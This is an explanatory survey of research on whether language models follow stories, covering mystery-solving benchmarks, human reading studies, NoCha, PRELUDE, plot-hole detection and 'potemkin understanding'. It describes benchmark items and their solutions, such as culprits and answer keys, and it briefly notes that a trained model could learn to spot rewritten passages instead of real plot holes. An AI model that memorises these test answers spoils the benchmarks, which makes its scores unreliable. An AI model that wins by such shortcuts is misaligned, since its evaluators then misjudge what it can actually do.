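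The answer key also has a flaw. For "The Man with the Twisted Lip", it marks the beggar Hugh Boone as right and Neville St. Clair as wrong, but in Conan Doyle's story Boone is St. Clair in disguise. People did worse than the gullible reader on this story. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people expected a twist and distrusted the obvious suspect, but some may have lost marks for seeing through the disguise. The key makes a similar mistake for Christie's "The Disappearance of Mr. Davenheim", where it marks Billy Kellett as wrong even though he is Davenheim in disguise. The comparison is suggestive, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

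### Solving the author instead of the case

Wagner and colleagues also instructed language models to write 25-paragraph mysteries, each with a culprit and an innocent person whom the clues would seem to incriminate. One of their simulated readers, Google's Gemini-3-flash, had information about these instructions, so it could infer that whoever looked guilty was probably innocent.

On five stories by Gemini-2.5-pro, this informed reader had a fair-play score of 0.401, compared with 0.213 for people and an estimated maximum of 0.455. On six stories by Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 0.480, 0.345 and 0.538. The informed reader hadn't seen any earlier stories by these models. It didn't always win, and it may have read some clues better than people did. But Wagner and colleagues think its main advantage probably came from knowing how the stories were made.

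Gemini-1.5-pro was even more predictable, because it gave the culprit the surname Blackwood in nine out of ten stories. After reading nine earlier stories by this model, the informed reader scored 0.308, above the estimated maximum of 0.234. That estimate came from only a few sampled continuations, so the reader could exceed it by luck.

Human novelists have habits too, though most are less obvious than this. A model that had read thirty mysteries by one writer might use the writer's habits to name the culprit in the thirty-first without following its plot.

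### A mystery with no last chapter

Charles Dickens died in 1870 before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and many writers have written their own endings. Wagner and colleagues use the book to explain the limits of the know-it-all reader. This reader would know how likely each ending was, given the chapters that exist, but not which one Dickens would have chosen. If four endings were equally likely, even this reader would have a loss of 2 bits on the answer.

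A reader can understand the half of *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* that Dickens wrote without being able to predict how it would have ended. The same is true of the early chapters of any completed novel if they leave the outcome open.

### Do people predict while they read?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much people infer as they read. Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued that readers automatically infer only what connects neighbouring sentences or comes very easily. In one of their experiments, people read about an actress who fell from the fourteenth storey. Memory tests suggested they had registered that something bad would happen, but not definitely that she would die.

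Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso proposed that readers actively look for explanations of why events happen and why characters act as they do. But they also thought that people don't usually forecast far ahead as they read. If so, a reader can build a good situation model, including causes and motives, without forming any definite expectation about the ending. Unlike a language model, which can't avoid predicting, a person can just read on to find out what happens.

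People do seem to have expectations on a smaller scale, because they slow down at words that a language model gives a low probability. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) measures a word's difficulty by its improbability and by how sharply it disrupts the path that the model's internal states had been following. Improbable words took about 4% longer to read than words that were easy by both measures. Disruption was almost unrelated to improbability (a correlation of 0.044) but also predicted slower reading, by a little under 1%, so improbability accounts for only part of the work that readers do.

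Word probabilities also fail to capture the effort of reinterpreting earlier text. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the last word forces readers to go back and treat "raced past the barn" as a description of the horse. Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen in which models' word probabilities systematically underestimated how hard people find such sentences. Readers of *Ackroyd* have to reinterpret a whole book in a similar way.

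### When models and readers are surprised together

Surprise at a whole event is closer to surprise at an ending. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain*, used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and two stories of 3,451 and 1,951 words. They showed the model each story one word at a time, had it write the next 20 words 30 times, and measured how much its internal representation of these continuations differed from that of the real text. Two groups of 30 people listened to the stories and moved a slider to show how surprised they were.

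The correlation between the model's surprise and people's was 0.383 across the 61 events of the first story, "Paranoia", and 0.689 across the 36 events of the second, "How to Draw". When the model wrote only one word ahead, the correlation was almost the same for "Paranoia", at 0.379, but fell to −0.462 for "How to Draw", so the model's surprise tended to be lower where people's was higher. Bella Summe, a student who worked on the study, told UChicago News in *Mapping surprise in the human mind, with help from AI* that people are surprised by an event as a whole, not by a word like "at" or "the".

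Zhang and colleagues also used brain scans of 22 other people who had listened to "Paranoia". They calculated a surprise score for each event from activity in a brain network that had predicted surprise in an unrelated learning task. The score correlated with the listeners' ratings (0.355) and with the model's surprise at 20 words (0.321), but not significantly with the model's surprise at one word or 30.

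In *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood tested prediction over a longer stretch of text. He gave GPT-3.5 a recap of a novel and a passage of about 900 words, and asked it to summarise the passage and predict what would happen next. He then measured the difference in meaning between that prediction and the model's own summary of the next passage. Comparing summaries removes most of the effect of style, so a model doesn't fail merely because it can't imitate the novelist's prose.

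Underwood made his own predictions for 51 passages from two novels he didn't know, *Now in November* and *Murder is Dangerous*. His errors correlated with the model's at 0.41, so one set accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. He was the only human reader. Some books were also easier than others for both him and the model, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the two novels rather than between passages. He also compared the model's errors on 25 novels with its name cloze scores for the same books, and found no sign that it did better on the books it had memorized.

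Underwood also found that the model's predictions for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* were worse at the ends of the original magazine instalments than at other chapter breaks. Conan Doyle ended the first instalment with the footprints of a gigantic hound. Underwood calls this a cherry-picked example, because he looked at seven serialised novels and didn't see the pattern in all of them. He also points out that surprise about who committed a murder builds over much more than 900 words.

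These correlations are evidence that some of the same moments are hard for models and people to predict, but they don't show that models and people made the same predictions or went wrong for the same reasons. A program that only tracks the topic could also fail to predict a sudden change of scene, and Zhang and colleagues don't compare their model with such a program. At the end of *Ackroyd*, neither a reader who had built a careful case against Paton nor a program that had lost track of who was in the house would predict Sheppard's name. To tell them apart, one would have to ask each beforehand to name a suspect and explain the choice.

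## How well models solve mysteries

Since 2022, researchers have asked models to name the culprits in stories that range from two-page puzzles to whole novels. For each test, it helps to know how many suspects there were and where the stories came from, because a model can score well by guessing or remembering the name. It also helps to know how people did, because a low score means little if most people get the story wrong too.

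### Short puzzles with a list of suspects

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) collected 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where amateur and professional writers publish detective stories of about 1,200 words. Near the end, a character typically announces that they know who did it, and the reader picks a name from a list, usually of four. Random guessing succeeds 24% of the time. An average of nearly 2,000 people have tried each puzzle, and their first answers were right 47% of the time. The site's ten best solvers got 80% to 90% right.

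In 2023, GPT-4 scored 27% when it had to answer at once and 38% when Del and Fishel asked it to think step by step first. When they gave it the author's explanation of the solution along with the story, it chose the right name 83% of the time. So GPT-4 could usually match a finished explanation to a suspect but had trouble coming up with the explanation itself. Some of its remaining errors may be due to the puzzles, since Del and Fishel acknowledge that some puzzles may be badly defined.

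Two studies tested newer models. In *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 42.9% when asked for an answer without further instructions. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight models scored 73.3% on a sample of 50 of the puzzles. That is well above the average for people but below the best solvers, and the small sample means a margin of error of more than ten points either way. Memory could account for part of the higher score, because the puzzles had been on a public website for years before developers trained these models.

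MuSR, which Sprague and colleagues published in 2024, includes murder mysteries in which the solver chooses between two suspects. People get 92.1% of them right. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, GPT-4o did best with 68.0%, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 60.8%.

It is much easier to guess between two suspects than among four, so scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. Suppose that a solver works out a fraction k of the cases and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Then

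accuracy = k + (1 − k)g

and one can use the accuracy to estimate k:

| Test | Solver | Accuracy | Estimated share worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Detective (g = 0.24) | GPT-4, step by step | 38% | 18% |
| True Detective | GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 25% |
| True Detective | Average person | 47% | 30% |
| True Detective | Best model on 50 puzzles | 73.3% | 65% |
| MuSR (g = 0.5) | GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 22% |
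| MuSR | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 36% |
| MuSR | Average person | 92.1% | 84% |

The estimate is rough, because a solver who has ruled out one of four suspects has a better chance than g of guessing correctly, and one who has fallen for a false clue has a worse chance. But it suggests that GPT-4o worked out only about a third of the MuSR cases, although it got two thirds right.

*ABACUS* (2026) describes a mistake by the model Kimi on a MuSR story in which someone poisons Murray with bleach. Both suspects, Gloria and Chris, could have obtained the bleach. Gloria has a motive, because Murray leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. The story gives no clear motive for Chris, a coach, but it mentions a three-year-old report about a player who accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. Kimi chose Chris, on the theory that Murray might have exposed or blackmailed him over the report, though the story mentions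 neither. When the researchers used a program to score each suspect's means, opportunity and motive separately and add up the scores, Gloria came out ahead, mainly because of her motive.

*Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) reports a similar mistake in a mystery about a woman killed with a crossbow. The culprit is Nicole, who owns a crossbow, was at the scene all day and has a history of acquaintances dying suspiciously. The model chose Isabelle, who belongs to an archery club and was in the kitchen. It explored several lines of reasoning before answering, but most ended in the same argument against Isabelle in different words. Both models picked up real details from the story but misjudged how much those details proved.

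A model can also choose the right suspect without sound reasoning. *AbductionBench* includes cases where the model's written reasoning doesn't support its correct answer. MuSR's mysteries have only two suspects, so this will happen often, and one right answer is very weak evidence that the model followed the story.

### Whole novels

In 2025 Kshitij Gupta published WHODUNIT, a test that uses mystery fiction by well-known authors such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle, with a median length of about 220 pages. The model reads the story, answers an open question such as "Who is the culprit?", and gets credit only if it gives the right name. Some versions change the characters' names to make it harder for the model to rely on memory. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) reports that GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of the stories, and that changing the names lowered this by only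 about 1% to 3%. The study didn't test any people.

Leelawat and Griffin take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o had seen the originals during training. Memory could play a large part even if the drop is small, because a model may still recognise a distinctive plot. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model solved most of the mysteries or remembered most of them.

It is also unclear how much GPT-4o had to work out. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) says that WHODUNIT uses the full texts of the novels. If those texts include the chapter where the detective explains the crime, a model can find the answer there. Naming the culprit would then show that it can find a fact in a long text, which isn't the ability in Sutskever's example.

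DetectiveQA, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, contains 1,200 questions in Chinese and English about detective novels that average over 100,000 tokens. People wrote the questions and the reasoning steps that lead to each answer, so researchers can score a model's steps as well as its conclusion. A right answer with the right steps is better evidence of comprehension than a name alone. Zou and Xu note that models had trouble finding the relevant evidence. They also point out that a model learns from each question what to look for, whereas a novel's reader has to decide which details matter.

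A direct test of Sutskever's example would use a full-length detective novel that came out after the model's training cutoff, and stop the text before the reveal. None of the tests in this section does this. The novels in WHODUNIT are old enough to be out of copyright, and those in DetectiveQA are at least two years old. The other two tests use stories that the models probably hadn't seen, but those stories are far shorter than a novel.

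### A board game as a test

Leelawat and Griffin based their own test on *Watson & Holmes*, a tabletop game in which players compete to solve a case. The publisher doesn't distribute the texts digitally, apart from a free tutorial case, so Leelawat and Griffin think models are unlikely to have trained on them. Players could still have discussed the solutions online.

In the game, players bid against each other to visit locations. Leelawat and Griffin removed the bidding so that the test would measure only reasoning. The solver reads an introduction of about 600 words and answers a few questions about the case. The solver then chooses a location from a list, reads about 160 words that may contain clues, and answers all the questions again. This repeats until the solver has visited all 15 or so locations. The eleven cases have 37 questions in total.

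The questions cover more than the culprit's identity. In the tutorial case, one question is exactly how John Bont died (he was injected with strychnine). The clues include foam around his mouth, a puncture wound in his chest, a small red stain on his shirt, and a recent purchase of strychnine and a medical kit. The solver also needs to know that strychnine is so bitter that Bont would have noticed it in food or tea. The solver has no list of options to guess from, and most questions require information from more than one location. A complete answer is therefore much stronger evidence that a model followed the story than a correct choice on True Detective or MuSR.

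GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 (nothing right, or misleading) to 3 (everything right), using a reference answer and detailed criteria for each grade. On a set of sample answers, it agreed exactly with human markers 87.4% of the time, while the markers agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. The researchers wrote those samples, so the check doesn't establish how well GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers.

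A solver's final score is the average grade after the last location. The progressive score averages the grades over all stages of the case, which rewards early answers. The overall score is the mean of the two.

| Solver | Progressive score | Final score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five people | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| Best person | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
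| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |

GPT-5's overall score is 0.30 higher than the best person's, but its final score is only 0.11 higher. About four fifths of its overall lead comes from giving better answers before it had all the evidence. It was already ahead of the average person after the introduction, before it had visited anywhere. Leelawat and Griffin say that these early answers were bold guesses based on several slight hints that people tend to miss. Familiarity with how detective stories usually turn out could also produce good early answers, and it would help most when there is little evidence. The final score is therefore a better guide to how well a model followed the case.

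### Reasoning models and the rise during 2025

Leelawat and Griffin report that models rose from the lower quartile of human players to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. They attribute roughly half of the rise to steady improvement from one release to the next and half to the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4.1, the best model without reasoning training, did about as well as the average person. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o3-pro scored higher overall than all five people. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored only 0.62, below the worst person's 0.89, so reasoning training wasn't sufficient to match people.

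The strongest results therefore don't come from next-token prediction alone. GPT-4.1 is somewhat closer to a pure predictor, though it also had post-training. Its score rose from 1.45 to 1.60 when it was asked to discuss the case before answering, but that difference is within the margin of error. Its performance therefore didn't clearly depend on writing out its reasoning.

The comparison with people is much less certain than "top 5%" suggests. It relies on five people, all computer science undergraduates at University College London, and the percentiles assume that human scores follow a bell curve. GPT-5 is estimated to be at the 98th percentile, with a 95% confidence interval from the 86th to the 100th. For GPT-4.1, the interval runs from 0 to the 91st. The starting point is also debatable, because the study places o1, an early reasoning model that it dates to September 2024, at the 77th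 percentile. At least one model was therefore well above the average person before 2025 began.

People might also have done better with more effort. A typical case took them about an hour, and those who spent 50% longer scored about 0.6 points higher on average. An extra 0.6 points would take the average person to 2.03, close to GPT-5's score, though slower players may have scored higher because they were more careful or more able. Only the top scorer on each case earned a bonus, which may have discouraged players who didn't expect to win.

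Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did worse relative to people on longer cases. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.1, and with only eleven cases, the longer ones could have been harder for models for reasons other than length. The cases range only from 1,900 to 4,000 words, and a 100,000-word detective novel is 25 times as long as the longest. High scores on *Watson & Holmes* therefore don't establish that the same models could solve a novel.

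The design also makes it easy for a model to change its answer, because at each stage it receives the introduction and every location it has visited, but not its previous answers. *AbductionBench* describes a test where models do see their earlier answers. They have to work out which group of hackers was behind an attack, with more evidence arriving over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 attempts, the model named the same group every time. It went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven attempts. The researchers had turned off or minimised the models' separate reasoning stage, which may have made revision less likely. A reader of a detective novel has to give up a suspect when new evidence clears them, but *Watson & Holmes* doesn't test whether a model that can see its earlier answer would do the same.

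### Finding clues without finding the culprits

Zou and Xu tested models on two new mystery stories in Chinese, of 120 and 134 numbered sentences. Before writing them, the author decided which facts would lead to the solution, then made those facts inconspicuous in the text. The models had to select the most important clue sentences, name everyone who took part in the killing, and explain their reasoning. They could name any number of people, and the instructions didn't say how many were guilty.

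Six models each read the first story five times. The story has 12 key sentences and six candidates, three of them guilty. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Key sentences found (of 12) | Guilty people named (of 3) | Innocent people named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
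| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The model that found the most key sentences named the fewest guilty people, and the one that found the fewest key sentences named the most. Similarly, in the second story, one attempt by Kimi K3 found ten of the 20 key sentences, more than any other attempt, but named five innocent people and nobody guilty. The best attempt overall, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found only five but named two of the three guilty people and no one else.

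So in this test, giving the correct name and finding the clues the author planted are not good evidence of each other. But the clue score compares the model's choices with the author's list, and other sentences can be relevant too. In every attempt at the second story that Zou and Xu could score, the model selected a sentence saying that the victim was strangled and hung from a tree, with only his own footprints leading up to it. That sentence earned no points, because the author considered it part of the puzzle and not a clue to its solution. Models also sometimes chose a sentence next to a key one. A model with a low clue score may therefore have reached its answer using sentences that weren't on the author's list.

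The first story's answer key also has a flaw. It counts the narrator as one of three guilty people, even though the narrator contributed to the death unknowingly. No model ever named the narrator. Some noticed what the narrator had done, and Kimi K3 described the narrator as an innocent tool. These models understood that part of the plot but didn't count an unwitting helper as a participant. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling models not to consider whether the narrator was lying.

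### Eight models and the same wrong suspects

Eight models read the second story five times each, and Zou and Xu could score 37 of the 40 attempts. Of the nine candidates, Brother Lei, Geng Baishun and Geng Baili were guilty. In 31 of the 37 attempts, the model's answer included the same three wrong candidates: Jia Changgeng, Director Huang and a man the story calls Father. In 16 of those, it named no one else. There are 84 ways to choose three people from nine, so chance can't explain so much agreement.

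The guilty men are much less conspicuous. After a fight, Geng Baishun limps on his left leg and walks with a crutch under his left arm. An injured person would normally hold the crutch on the other side. The author intends this as a sign that he is faking, but never says that anything is odd about the crutch. In six of the 37 attempts, the model selected the sentence about the crutch as a clue, and each time it named Geng Baishun. The models gave their clues and suspects together, so the crutch may have led them to him, or they may have noticed it because they already suspected him.

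The story describes Jia Changgeng's suspicious behaviour at length, and the author meant readers to suspect him. In 15 attempts, models named at least one guilty person, but in 13 of those they also named Jia. Models also seemed to select evidence of guilt more readily than evidence of innocence. In 25 attempts they selected a sentence that raises suspicion, but they never selected the neighbouring sentence, which provides an alibi. The alibi is weak, however, because it covers someone's whereabouts only "most of the time".

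These results suggest that the models gave too much weight to the most noticeable parts of the text, much as the gullible reader takes clues at face value. If so, asking several models and trusting the majority would be a poor way to solve a mystery, because the same passages could mislead all of them. The results also suggest that the models weren't relying on the genre rule that the obvious suspect is rarely guilty, since that would have made them less likely to name Jia as the culprit.

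But part of the agreement may come from how the question is worded. The second story also looks back at the death of a man called Uncle Six, the subject of the first story. The first story's answer key lists both Father and Director Huang as guilty. The question about the second story is who took part in the homicide, but it doesn't specify which death, and the answer key counts only two later ones. Some models discussed all the deaths, so naming Father and Director Huang could have been reasonable. Neither answer key lists Jia as guilty, so naming him is better evidence of a real mistake.

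It is also unclear whether models make this mistake more than people do. Thousands of people have played the two stories as online games, but Zou and Xu haven't yet analysed their answers. A mystery writer tries to mislead human readers, so if most players also accused Jia, the models' answers would show only that the writer succeeded. The test is also limited to two stories, and the team that designed it produced the stories and runs the games. The team therefore has an interest in concluding that its false trails work, and Zou and Xu cite the models' shared mistake as evidence that they do.

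Memory, at least, is an unlikely explanation for the results. The models had no web access, and Zou and Xu tested them on the first story the day it came out and on the second within ten days of its release. They can't rule out that a model had trained on the stories, but a model that remembered the solution should have named the right people.

Zou and Xu suggest two further experiments, which they haven't yet run. One is to mark the key sentences and see whether the models then name different people. If they did, that would suggest they had originally failed partly because they missed the clues. The other is to change an important fact and see whether the answer changes as it should. For example, if the story were changed so that Geng Baishun held the crutch under his right arm, a model that had used the clue should become less likely to accuse him.

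## Tests of comprehension that do not ask for the ending

A reader with a good situation model can judge whether a statement about the book is true, notice when the story contradicts itself, and work out what would follow if one fact were different. Mystery writers try to keep readers from guessing the culprit, and testing these other abilities avoids that problem.

Ordinary reading tests no longer separate good models from better ones. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a test as solved once a model gets 80% right, and lists reading comprehension among the subjects that account for most of the solved tests. Scores often drop on a new test, either because it is harder or because the models had already seen material from the old one.

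Some tests on whole books mainly cover what the text states. LiteraryQA, one of three tests used in *Storyline Trees* (2026), uses questions from an older collection, NarrativeQA, with the faulty ones cleaned up. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) class NarrativeQA as descriptive, meaning it tests whether a reader has understood explicit plot elements. Three other tests require more inference.

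### True and false claims about recent novels

For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues asked people who had read recent novels to write pairs of claims about them. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. The books average 127,000 tokens. The model receives a whole book and one claim, briefly explains its reasoning, and answers true or false. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly.

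One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She can't because the "key" is actually the cure for a poison. A reader who had only searched the text for "key" and "portal" could easily miss this.

Scoring by pairs penalises a model that tends to give the same answer. If a model answers "true" with probability t regardless of the claim, it gets a pair right with probability t(1 − t). That probability peaks at 25% when t is 0.5 and falls to 9% when t is 0.9. This may be why several small models scored below 25%.

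GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 41% of them. Karpinska and colleagues also gave 152 single claims to other people who had read the same books, and their answers matched the official ones on 148 (97.4%). If the four mismatches fell in different pairs, these readers would have scored about 95% on pairs. People who have read the books therefore find these questions easy, so a model's failures on them are more informative than its failures on a hard mystery.

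For a sample of 121 pairs, Karpinska and colleagues also asked how much of the book a reader needs to judge each pair. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, a longer passage was enough for 39.7%, and the remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on the pairs that needed only a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book. They were much better at finding a sentence planted in a long text. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo had found every planted sentence in a standard test with texts of 128,000 tokens, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 40.2% of the NoCha pairs right. Models often gave inaccurate explanations for correct answers.

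*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that models had largely mastered the public part of NoCha by August 2025. But that part covers classic novels, which Karpinska and colleagues thought the models had probably trained on. The researchers keep the claims about newer books private, but those books, published in 2023 and 2024, are now old enough to be in the training data of recent models too. A high score today would therefore be weaker evidence of comprehension than the same score in 2024.

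Developers can also train a model for this kind of test. In *CLIPPER* (2025), researchers had a model write true and false claims from outlines and summaries of books, then trained models on those claims. This made the models significantly better at judging claims about stories. NoCha remained harder than the researchers' own test, probably because its human-written claims depend on details that outlines leave out.

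A situation model also includes what characters know, and marking related questions together is useful for testing whether a language model can track this. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compares reasoning models with others on several tests of this ability. The reasoning models had the clearest advantage on FANToM, which gives credit only if a model answers every question of a given type correctly.

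### Does a new backstory fit the book?

In PRELUDE, the model reads an invented account of what a character did before the book began and decides whether it is consistent with the book. Yu and colleagues had two language models write 795 backstories for 40 characters from 13 novels. Four people who knew the novels well then labelled the backstories. In 88% of cases, the decision requires evidence from more than one part of the book.

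One backstory has Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, travelling to Goa as a Jesuit and secretly studying an Indian medical text, which made him an expert on poisons. No single sentence in the novel rules this out, but the annotators rejected it because Faria never shows such expertise and doesn't speak Hindi. They accepted another in which he entered the University of Bologna at the age of 12 to study theology and chemistry. The novel doesn't mention that either, but it suits a man of his learning. Deciding whether a backstory fits is partly a matter of judgement, and trained annotators agreed substantially but not perfectly.

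Three other people who knew the books judged 100 of the backstories. Yu and colleagues checked both the answers and the reasons behind them.

| Solver | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the book | 68.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the book | 65.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with excerpts | 66.0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with excerpts | 66.3% | 47% |
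| OpenAI's Deep Research, with web search | 63% | 51% |

The first column averages three attempts for most models, and the second is for each model's best attempt. More than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with about one in 27 of people's. A tester who looked only at the answers would overestimate how much the model understood.

The test is less suitable for judging whether a model can understand an unseen book. The backstories were new, but the novels included some of the most famous ever written, and the best score came from a model that received no text from the book. Other models received excerpts of about 20,000 tokens chosen by a search program, so a model could fail because the program missed the relevant passage. The annotators also had to treat characters' statements as true unless the novel later exposed them as lies, which a reader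 of a detective novel can't safely do. The method would work just as well on a new novel. The models in the study are all from 2025 or earlier.

### Finding plot holes

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. They call a statement in a story a continuity error if its opposite follows from everything else true in the story, together with what its readers believe. This definition builds on Lewis's account of truth in fiction. One of Lewis's examples is Dr Watson's war wound, which is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

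Flawed Fictions is a test made from old stories. Language models divided the stories into three acts, picked a fact from the first act of each, and rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. Each altered story joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third. For example, if a miller is blind in the first act, the later acts come from a version in which he can see, so he might recognise a thief by his red coat. People checked the results and kept about 70%. The test contains 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, with an average length of 731 words.

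For the first score, the model decides whether the story has a plot hole. For the second, it must also pick out a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. Always answering "no plot hole" earns about 50% on both scores. Nine undergraduates studying English provided the human results on 50 of the stories.

| Solver | Short stories: plot hole or not | Short stories: right sentences too | Longer stories: plot hole or not | Longer stories: right sentences too |
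|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as people. It did much worse on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, but we don't know how far people's scores would fall on those. More written reasoning didn't reliably help. At its highest setting, o3-mini wrote over 5,000 tokens of reasoning per story but scored lower at finding the right sentences than it did at its lowest setting.

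When people made mistakes, they had usually overlooked a detail, whereas models often reported plot holes that weren't there. The models took a character's bluff for an inconsistency, miscounted how many characters were still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. The first two mistakes suggest a faulty situation model, and the third a poor grasp of the genre. A simpler program that looked for pairs of contradictory sentences scored only 4% at finding the right ones, because sentences that clash in isolation often make sense in context.

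Gurung and colleagues later trained models on the yes-or-no version, rewarding them only for correct answers. The models improved, but not necessarily at comprehension. Only the stories with plot holes contain passages rewritten by a language model, so a model could learn to detect the rewriting instead of the plot holes. Asking for the contradicted sentence guards against this, since that sentence comes from the original first act.

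### Potemkin understanding

When a person passes a well-designed exam, we usually assume they can do more than answer those particular questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this assumption may fail for machines. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways, and a good examiner chooses questions that expose those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

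They express this formally. Let X be the set of all statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation f marks each member of X as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions with the following property:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation of the concept still differs from the correct one. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

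The idea extends to stories. Suppose everyone who reads the story of Mara's tea comes away with one of three beliefs: Mara poisoned a cup meant for her brother, the brother poisoned Mara, or she died naturally. The question "Who poisoned the tea?" separates these beliefs, so it could serve as a keystone. But a model might answer "Mara" and also claim that the brother drank the poison. No reader in the example believes that, so an examiner who had prepared only for human mistakes wouldn't think to check for it.

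Mancoridis and colleagues looked for cases in which a model could define a concept but not apply it. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, asking for a definition first and then for an application. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly stated that its own words didn't rhyme.

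The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the proportion of later questions about correctly defined concepts that a model got wrong. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 1 means the model did no better than guessing.

| Task | Overall potemkin rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
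| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 (27.5% of answers wrong) | 0.47, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.66, Qwen2-VL |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 0.23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62, Qwen2-VL |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 0.29, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.52, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL |

A model could have a concept that is slightly wrong but consistent, or it could apply the concept inconsistently. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and asked them separately to classify it. The answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average across nine models, 32% of the time for GPT-4o, and under 2% of the time for the reasoning model o3-mini.

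They also devised an automatic check. It starts from an exam question that the model answered correctly. The model writes related questions, answers them, and then grades its answers. Sometimes it has to write a slightly wrong answer on purpose, so that it can't do well by approving everything. In about 31% of cases, the model rejected an answer it had meant to be right or approved one it had meant to be wrong. For example, one model correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and later rejected that answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound, because the check misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it.

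### Objections to the potemkin study

Nobody gave the same questions to people, which is an obvious gap in the study. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students often memorise a definition without being able to use it. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and people would have a potemkin rate too. The post still suggests that this rate would probably be below 20% to 30%, and accepts the study as some evidence that models generalise badly.

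Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about definitions. They repeated the analysis, this time counting a model as having passed only if it also made several correct classifications, and models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This helps to show that the definition alone wasn't the problem, but it doesn't replace a comparison with people.

Another objection in the post is that doubling the rates makes them look worse. The post gives halved figures for all three tasks, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rates. Models did fail about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

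Some of these failures may have causes that matter little for following a plot. Models process tokens rather than sounds, which makes rhymes and syllables difficult for them. Some psychology questions were about whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three experts. Neither of these explains the failures in game theory, where the answers are exact. The rates may also be quite different for current models, since the study's models are well over a year old.

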